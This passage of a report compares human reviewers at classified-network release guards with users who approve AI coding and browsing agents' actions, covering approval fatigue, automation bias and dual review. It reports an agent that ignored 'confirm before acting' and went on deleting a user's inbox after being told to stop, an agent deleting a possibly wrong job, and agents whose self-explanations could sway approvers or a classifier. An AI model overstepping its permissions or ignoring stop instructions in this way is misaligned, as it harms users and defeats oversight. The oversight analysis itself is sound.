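| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the original experiment, the mouse sweep worked almost as well after 20 boxes as after one. In the replication its effect faded, although people who had to sweep were still more than twice as likely to notice the change as those who saw ordinary boxes. Designs that imposed a delay also helped, but some became less effective with repetition. In the 2014 experiment, only sweeping and retyping, which made people handle the changed text itself, held up under repetition.

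All these designs direct attention to one known line, but a violation could be in any of the 360 objects in a presentation. A guard could make the reviewer retype the name of the destination network, which should prevent some approvals for the wrong network. Retyping would not help the reviewer notice that a sentence about an aircraft crossing the coast reveals the radar's range.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

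Most of these experiments used students or paid online volunteers. Evidence on trained professionals comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, defines alert fatigue as doctors becoming less responsive to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. At two large American medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

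*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals produced more than 4.4 million alerts, and staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient orders generated more than three alerts per drug. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of warnings about drug combinations, and noted that override rates had stayed high for 20 years.

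An override rate, like a reviewer's approval rate, does not show how many decisions were wrong, but some overrides clearly were. The researchers in Saudi Arabia assessed a sample of 307 alerts and found that allergy alerts were among those staff most often overrode inappropriately. Such overrides could expose patients to reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make doctors override alerts out of habit, including the ones that matter. But it cites evidence that the software that issues these alerts has cut medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%. A check that people usually dismiss can still be worth having if they heed it in enough important cases.

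### Warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that people do not inevitably ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users clicked through only 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 9% of its warnings about fraudulent sites. For Chrome the figures were 23% and 18%.

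Users were more likely to click through warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, doing so for 33% of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. They had good reason to treat these warnings differently from those about malicious software, which were nearly always correct, because identity warnings often result from a badly configured server rather than an attack.

Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 82% of the most common identity warnings, but only 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. About half of the clicks through the common warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the expired certificate. Firefox remembered sites that a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings, which may be one reason they heeded warnings more often than Chrome users.

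Requiring more clicks seemed to make little difference. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to bypass, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third, apparently because they had already decided to proceed. Redesign was more effective. When Google later changed Chrome's identity warning, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

A browser displays a warning only when it suspects a problem, but many guards request approval for every file. If one file in 100 contains a violation, the release screen is a false alarm 99% of the time, which makes it more like a drug alert than a malware warning. A better-designed screen would probably help, but showing it less often for harmless files might help more.

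### Four minutes per file

A reviewer who receives 120 files in an eight-hour shift and takes no breaks has four minutes for each. That may be enough for a one-page timetable. The 30-slide presentation in the earlier example took an estimated 85 minutes, and reviewing 120 like it in one shift would take more than 21 reviewers.

Suppose instead that an average file needs six minutes. One reviewer can then check 80 of the day's 120 files, and the other 40 wait. The backlog reaches 200 files after a five-day week and 800 after four weeks. At that point, a new file will wait ten working days.

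Queues form even when the reviewer can keep up on average, because files arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. If arrivals are random and checking times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

s × u / (1 − u),

where s is the average checking time and u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. With six-minute checks, the wait is 24 minutes at 80% and 54 minutes at 90%. At 95% it is nearly two hours. A manager who tries to keep the reviewer fully occupied will therefore create long delays, and the officers waiting for files will complain.

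The reviewer can remove the delay without asking anyone by checking each file in four minutes instead of six. Researchers who study factory inspection often estimate the effect of shorter searches with a simple model in which each minute of searching finds the same fraction of the remaining faults. Under this model, if a reviewer misses 20% of violations after six minutes, the miss rate after t minutes is 0.2^(t/6).

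| Files per shift | Minutes per file | Miss rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 20% |
| 120 | 4 | 34% |
| 240 | 2 | 58% |
| 480 | 1 | 76% |

The model is crude. An expert looks first where violations are likely, so they should find more in the early minutes than later. A reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge will miss some violations however long they look.

Experiments confirm that hurrying causes errors. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. It was a small pilot study, but its participants were professionals doing a familiar task.

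Reading has similar limits. Rayner and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on speed reading and concluded that people are unlikely to double or triple their reading speed without understanding less. Duggan and Payne (2009) found that when time was short, skimming helped people remember a text's important points but not its minor details. In release review, a violation may be a minor detail. A reviewer who skims a report on radar maintenance could learn what it is about and still overlook a range figure in a footnote.

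An organisation could measure how long a proper check takes for each type of file and limit each reviewer's daily load accordingly. This would give reviewers more time for each file, which reminders to be careful don't do. Files above the limit would wait or go to someone else, and submitters would have to accept the delay or pay for more staff. The guard could also record how long each file was open. A reviewer who approves a 30-slide presentation in 20 seconds certainly hasn't checked it fully, although one who keeps it open for an hour may not have done so either.

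### Files that have passed a filter

By the time the reviewer sees a file, the guard may already have searched it for forbidden words and checked its format. If the screen shows a green tick beside each test, the reviewer may look less closely. Researchers use two overlapping terms for this. Complacency means monitoring an automatic system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself.

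In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. They knew the aid could make mistakes and the gauges could not. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

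A guard's filters can lead a reviewer into two kinds of error. If no filter flags a file, the reviewer may miss a Secret sentence in it. If a filter flags a harmless file, the reviewer may hold it without checking whether the filter was right.

Expertise offers limited protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose the right category 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who had completed training in using AI. Those who received some deliberately flawed advice from a language model scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose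 advice contained no errors.

In their review of earlier research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention. A hurried reviewer who also has to answer submitters' calls is therefore more likely to rely on the filter's green ticks.

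Relying on a filter is partly reasonable. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 files passed the filter and only two of those contained violations, so the share of files with violations fell from 1% to about 0.2%.

But suppose that both of the remaining violations were indirect statements, which a search for forbidden words can't detect. There were two such files among the original 1,000 and still two among the 950, so a file that passes the filter is no less likely to contain this kind of violation. The reviewer can safely spend less time looking for codenames but should look just as hard for revealing sentences. The message "no listed codewords found; meaning not checked" would be more useful than a tick labelled "passed", which doesn't show this difference.

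The guard could also withhold the filter's result until the reviewer has made a provisional decision. This would keep the first judgement independent, but it would take longer and the filter could not help direct the search. Accountability may also help. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Release reviewers are already accountable for leaks, but few leaks come to light. Regularly asking reviewers to explain a sample of ordinary approvals might have more effect.

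### Habit and reasoned economy of effort

Someone who approves a request quickly may have stopped paying attention, or may have sensibly decided that the request doesn't need much. Software licences illustrate the second possibility. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study of more than 90,000 American households in which only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. It also cites an estimate that reading privacy policies would take a person about 200 hours a year, and calls not reading them a reasonable response to the time required.

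People can usually explain why they don't read these agreements. Participants in *Blind Consent?* said that agreements were long, all the same and irrelevant, and that they had no choice but to agree. Changing how long the agreement seemed on a simulated music website made people understand it better and reject it more often. This should have made less difference if people skipped agreements purely out of habit.

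Money can affect attention too. In a new version of their experiment, Busse and colleagues paid some participants for each properly signed message they opened, and cancelled the accumulated bonus if they opened one from an unknown signer. The bonus was at most 50 cents, but it reduced errors by 12 to 14 percentage points. At least some of the inattention in such experiments therefore seems to occur because participants have little at stake.

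One way to tell whether a reviewer at a guard is saving effort or approving by habit is to see whether their effort varies with the risk. A reviewer who takes one minute over a bus timetable and an hour over a radar presentation is saving effort on the low-risk file. If both take ten seconds, the reviewer has probably stopped examining files.

Reviewers can catch more violations by spending less time on routine files and more on complex ones than by treating every file alike. Suppose that 100 of the day's 120 files are routine forms, of which 0.1% contain violations, and the other 20 are complex files, of which 5.5% do. That makes 1.2 violations a day on average. Under the same model as before, a reviewer who spends four minutes on every file would miss about 103 violations in a year of 250 working days. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each form and 14 on each complex file would work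 the same eight hours a day but miss only about 21.

Spending less time on low-risk files works only if the reviewer is right about which files are risky. An insider who learned that forms get two minutes could hide a secret in one. If reviewers shorten checks privately, nobody can find out that their assumption about the risk is wrong. The organisation should therefore decide openly which files get a shorter check, and fully examine a random sample of them to test the assumed 0.1% risk.

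The remedy depends on why the reviewer approves requests without careful review. If the cause is habit, an organisation can vary the screen, make the reviewer respond to specific content and schedule breaks, since attention partly recovers with rest. These measures would mostly annoy a reviewer who has correctly concluded that most requests are harmless. That reviewer needs fewer pointless requests and better information about which files are risky. If the reviewer has underestimated the harm a leak would do, the organisation has to correct that belief, which a new screen design won't do.

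## Approval prompts for AI agent actions

Like reviewers at a guard, people who use AI agents have to decide whether to examine each request or approve it and get on with their work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. The user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps. Many agents ask the user for permission before some of those steps.

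### How the pause works

The model writes out each command, but an ordinary program around it, which developers often call a harness, has to run it. To get approval, the harness displays the command and waits for the user to say yes or no. If the user says yes, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next step. If the user says no, the model can try something else or ask what the user wants.

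The harness has to enforce the pause for approval, because a model may not follow an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Designers choose which actions need approval, just as organisations choose which releases go to a guard's reviewer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before every file write and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because such a write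 could change the agents' own permissions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires programs to get the user's explicit consent before using any tool. But the standard has no means of enforcing this, as *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) points out.

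### What one prompt asks of the user

Suppose a programmer's tests fail because the disk is full, and the programmer tells a coding agent to free some space. The agent looks through the folders, and this appears on the screen:

```
The agent wants to run a command:

    rm -rf build ../shared/cache

Reason: delete temporary files so that the tests can run

  1. Yes
  2. Yes, and don't ask again for "rm" commands
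  3. No, and tell the agent what to do instead
```

The command `rm` deletes files without moving them to a recycling bin. The letters `r` and `f` make it delete whole folders without further warnings. The folder `build` is inside the project, and the programmer can probably recreate its contents in a few minutes. The two dots in `../shared/cache` stand for the folder above the project, so the command also deletes something outside it. A cache usually holds temporary copies, but this one might contain a colleague's results from a week of computing.

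The prompt doesn't show what is in either folder, who else uses them or whether a backup exists. The programmer also has to decide whether "free some space" was meant to include a shared folder. Choosing the second option would also approve every later deletion.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show the user only the raw command on a single line. Short commands can be as hard to judge as long ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell users enough, and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

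### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says the constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic later reported a 97% approval rate in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It said a rate that high suggests many users are clicking reflexively, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Since August 2026, a classifier has replaced the user as the default reviewer for many customers.

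As at a guard, the approval rate reveals very little about attention if most requests are harmless. Let p be the prevalence of bad requests, f the false-hold rate (acceptable requests refused) and m the miss rate (bad requests approved). Then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm.

The first term counts the acceptable requests that the user approves, and the second counts the bad ones that the user approves. If two users have the same false-hold rate, but one catches every bad request and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by exactly p. When one request in 100 is bad, that difference is only one percentage point.

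The four imaginary users in this table all approve 93% of requests.

| User | p | f | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every bad request and nothing else | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Examines requests and makes some mistakes | 1% | 6.3% | 20% |
| Refuses 7% of requests at random | 1% | 7% | 93% |
| Refuses only acceptable requests | 1% | 7.1% | 100% |

Neither refusals nor approvals show whether users are checking for danger. A user may have good reason to refuse a harmless request, such as preferring a different tool for the job.

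If bad requests are common, the approval rate sets a lower limit on how many of them users miss. Users who approve 93% of requests refuse only 7%, so if 10% of requests were bad, they would miss at least 30% of the bad ones. Users who approve 97% would miss at least 70%. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests are bad, so the difference between 93% and 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that newer models proposed fewer bad actions.

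Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse when they object to something. The lower rate for individual requests doesn't show that users read them carelessly, because a plan contains more to object to, such as the design of a new feature.

Researchers would get better evidence by giving users requests known to be bad, timing how long users look at them, and checking whether the results change as users see more requests.

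### Tests with known bad actions

Anthropic ran the largest such test, with 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

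This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands while busy with something else. The exact rate may not apply to ordinary users, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace manual approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Yan's participants, who worked outside the software industry, did better. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, which included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, spending an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

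Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. People most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight (88%), which many travellers might welcome. Without that action, the miss rate falls to 32%. But about a third of participants let the agent read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

These rates can be used to test the inference from the 93% approval rate. With p = 7/18, f = 6% and m = 40%, the formula gives an approval rate of 73%. If only 1% of requests had been for unwanted actions and people had made errors at the same rates, they would have approved about 93.5%. People who stop three in five unwanted actions could therefore produce almost the same approval rate that Anthropic reported. They would probably stop fewer if unwanted actions were that rare, but the approval rate would hardly change.

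Several differences could explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much more. Yan's participants had no other work to do, saw only 18 requests, and often encountered bad ones. Their prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money.

### Attention is not enough

A user who reads the whole prompt may still not know whether the action is necessary. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with services such as a travel-booking tool. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't require. The researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might collect too much.

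Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. Better knowledge of the task would have prevented many of these errors, but some people evidently didn't mind sharing more than necessary. Participants were more cautious with sensitive data, and withheld their Social Security numbers 46% of the time even when the task required them.

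Users also have to judge an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The instructions warned that passing the supplied tests didn't guarantee correct code, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those tests didn't detect. Participants found and fixed these defects in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code four or five out of five.

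They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. Still, the time they took was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent with 12 employees of a technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could follow the agent's steps, look at its screenshots and intervene.

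### What changes with experience

In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in agent users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

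*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and they may have overstated their care. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

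Many of the practitioners review risky requests more carefully, which blind habit wouldn't explain. Salerno and colleagues found that 77% looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. The interviews suggest why people put less effort into other requests. One practitioner complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

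A single failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one good result may be enough to make people relax. Programming skill helped participants find defects, but experience with agents didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

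An Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they gradually let the agent run without approving each action. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems. Anthropic cautions that part of the shift may come from people changing default settings that never suited them.

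By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Approval rates don't count the actions these settings let through. A user who reads every remaining prompt closely may have approved the most dangerous commands in advance.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules before the simulated day began and then answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of this group separately, and their rules determined which prompts they saw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue.

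### Agent-written code that nobody reviews

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a program that someone can merge into the shared version. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI systems alone had reviewed most of the others. Humans had reviewed 16%.

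However, people don't review all of each other's code either. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, a human had reviewed 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% on code written by people. These figures include requests that nobody merged, and a developer can read code without leaving a record.

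Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that, of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, 44% had no human reviewer other than the author. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 67% for Claude Code, but these differences are uncertain because the sample averaged fewer than 40 pull requests per agent. If an agent wrote code under a developer's account and only that developer reviewed it, Amplifying would count it as unreviewed, even if the developer read all of it before merging.

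Other evidence suggests that people treat agents' work more strictly than their colleagues'. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of humans'. When nobody but the author had approved the change, they merged 12% of agents' requests and 61% of humans'. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

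People also seem to choose which agent changes to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in projects that sometimes merge code without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The share of agent requests that went unreviewed also fell steadily over the study period. Reviewers look more like they were judging risk than growing indifferent, although these figures don't show whether they judged it correctly.

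### Where the guard reviewer is better placed

A release reviewer has to know the subject and hold a clearance, and many organisations also train reviewers and appoint them in writing, but anyone can approve an agent's actions. The programmer with the full disk might not know what `-rf` means, and Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that using agents more wouldn't teach the programmer to spot the agents' mistakes.

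The guard reviewer is also usually separate from the person who wants the release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal while supervising the system that pursues it. Refusing a command delays the user's own work. The user resembles an officer who releases their own file, or the SIGMA users who confirmed their own commands. Unlike that officer, who wrote the file, the agent's user may be seeing the command for the first time.

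Approvers at a guard are more formally accountable than agent users, because the log names them and a bad release can lead to prosecution. Agent users often suffer from their own mistakes, so they have a direct reason to be careful with their own files. They have less reason to protect a colleague's results in a shared folder, especially if nobody can tell afterward who approved the deletion. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions.

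Some tools available to an agent's user tie an approval to what the person saw. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that the code-hosting site GitHub records which version of a change a reviewer approved and, if the project has turned on the relevant protection, cancels the approval when the code changes afterwards. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` may offer no such assurance, because the script can still change after the user approves the command.

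The volume of requests is also harder on the agent's user than on a guard reviewer, although each request is shorter. Anthropic says users can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. At the eight seconds Yan's participants took, 200 prompts would take 27 minutes. If the user needed a minute to check the folders behind each command, the total would be more than three hours. A guard reviewer with 120 files a day may be just as overloaded, but reviewing is that person's job, and the organisation can see the queue and add staff.

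### Where the agent's user is better placed

A user who is asked to approve an agent's action knows what they asked for, while a guard reviewer often has to learn the purpose of a release from the officer who submitted it. Anthropic describes a case in which someone told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster for the closest match by name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. The user could probably have recognised the wrong job at once, but an outside reviewer would have had to ask.

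The user's advantage is smaller when the facts are technical. A user who knows why the disk needs space may still not know what the shared cache contains. Before approving the deletion, the user can ask the agent to list the cache's contents, which takes seconds, and can refuse without explaining the delay to anyone.

Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. If the agent damages a file in a project that keeps earlier versions, the user can restore it, so approving routine edits quickly may be sensible. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on backups and version control for this reason, and preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally. But an email can't be recalled once an agent has sent it, and neither can a Secret paragraph once it is on an unclassified network. A user who is asked to approve an irreversible action faces the same problem as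 a guard reviewer, but hasn't had the reviewer's training.

### When the agent describes its own request

An officer can also describe a file misleadingly, but the guard shows the reviewer the same file that would leave the network. An agent's user sees a command rather than its effects, often alongside the agent's own explanation. In the example, "delete temporary files" is the agent's interpretation of the shared cache. If the agent has misunderstood what the folder is for, its explanation will contain the same mistake as its command.

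Anthropic hides such explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision, but human users usually see them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

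An attacker could also exploit users who approve without checking. Even without an attacker, a clear and plausible explanation can make a bad request easier to approve. In the example, a list of the files the command would delete, showing who owns each one and when it was last used, would help the programmer more than a better-written reason. The harness could gather that list from the disk, without relying on the agent's account of what the folder contains.

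## Second reviewers, rules and classifiers

A prompt that lists the files at risk helps only if the programmer reads it. A release through a guard often depends on one person's attention in the same way. An organisation can reduce that dependence by adding a second reviewer, letting fixed rules release some data, or giving the decision to a classifier, here meaning a program that judges whether an item is safe or dangerous.

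### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Under dual review, a violation gets out only if both reviewers miss it. If each reviewer misses a share m of violations and their errors are independent, the share that both miss is m². If each misses 30%, both miss 9%.

Two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some violations are harder to see than others. Suppose that 20% of violations are subtle, like the sentence about the aircraft crossing the coast, and each reviewer misses 90% of those and 15% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Even if the two never speak, they both miss 81% of the subtle violations and about 2% of the plainer ones. Together they miss 18% of all violations, twice the 9% they would miss if their errors were independent.

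In general, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same violations. In the example it is about 0.43. The table shows the results for two reviewers who each miss 30%.

| ρ | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
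|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The second reviewer also needs time. In the earlier model of hurried checking, a reviewer misses 20% of violations after six minutes and about 45% after three. Suppose an organisation introduces dual review without hiring anyone, so two people spend three minutes each on a file instead of one person spending six. If their errors are independent, they both miss 20% of violations, the same share that one person missed before. If ρ is 0.5, they both miss 32%, which is worse than a single six-minute review.

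Breast screening provides figures on how much a second reviewer catches. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 examinations in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion, and a woman went for further tests if either wanted them. This resembles dual review at a guard, where either reviewer can hold a file. The first readers found 616 cancers, the second readers found another 82, and a separate check by a supervising radiologist found six. Doctors diagnosed 162 more in the two years before the next screening.

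Of these 866 cancers, the first readers missed 29%, and both readers missed 19%. The second readers caught about a third of what the first had missed, which is close to the table's row for ρ = 0.5. Some of the 162 later cancers may not have been visible on the original images, so the readers were probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. The second readers added 530 false alarms, or 6.5 for each extra cancer they found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers. Coolen and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists would have read differently without a second reader to rely on.

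### When the second person relies on the first

A second reviewer who knows a colleague has approved a file has some reason to think it is safe. Disagreeing also takes effort and may annoy the colleague. If each reviewer assumes the other is the careful one, their two reviews together may be less thorough than one proper review.

Screening records show part of this effect. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.1 million examinations in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others couldn't. At women's first screenings, when the first reader wanted further tests, seeing that decision made the second reader more likely to agree (74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who couldn't see it). When the first reader saw no problem, seeing the decision apparently had no effect, as second readers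 asked for tests in 2.3% of cases either way.

This is mildly encouraging for dual review, in which the second person nearly always follows an approval. But Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83% of cancers when second readers couldn't see the first opinion and 76% when they could. The English data showed no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Seniority may matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The study found no harm to patients, but it had too few cases per pair of readers to rule it out.

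Hospital nurses provide a closer parallel to a busy release desk. Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a dose before one of them gives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in one such hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose. The remaining checks were incomplete or didn't happen.

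Where the rules required double-checking, it made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with it, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may check more seriously when they have chosen to, or those who asked for a check may have been more careful to begin with. The study could not separate these explanations, and it had too few independent checks to show whether those work. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

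*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* suggests why so few checks are independent. In the paediatric units it describes, two registered nurses had to sign for each dose, but the units often had too few staff and too little time for a full second check. Some nurses also thought it pointless to repeat a calculation for a familiar patient. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A review of the research, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, lists interruptions and crowded wards among the other obstacles.

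The evidence on double-checking is limited. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.

A guard could enforce independence more easily than a hospital ward can. It could send the file to the second reviewer without showing the first decision, or even whether there had been one. It could also choose the second reviewer at random, so that two friends don't always sign for each other. To make their errors less similar, one reviewer could concentrate on hidden objects and the other on what the words reveal, which would give each kind of violation one thorough check instead of two hurried ones.

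### Checking the log afterwards

An audit of the log is also a second check, but it happens after the release. Australian rules require one every month. An audit can't undo a leak, but it may let an organisation limit the damage and retrain a careless reviewer.

Landwehr complains that audit trails are too long and boring for people to check well, and this applies even to conscientious auditors. A false release looks like any other approval in the log, so to find one an auditor must reread the file, knowing that someone has already approved it.

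In the earlier example, the careful reviewer approved 972 of 1,000 files, including two violations. An auditor who reread 50 of those 972 at random would have a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two. If this happened every month, the chance of finding at least one violation in a year would be about 72%, assuming the auditor recognised every violation. Audits of this size are therefore better at revealing that a reviewer makes mistakes than at finding a particular leak.

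Software can examine every log entry without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. Landwehr recommended such tools but warned that "defeating the tools becomes equivalent to defeating the auditing controls". For example, an insider who learned that the software flags transfers above ten megabytes could send a large file in pieces.

### Guards without operators

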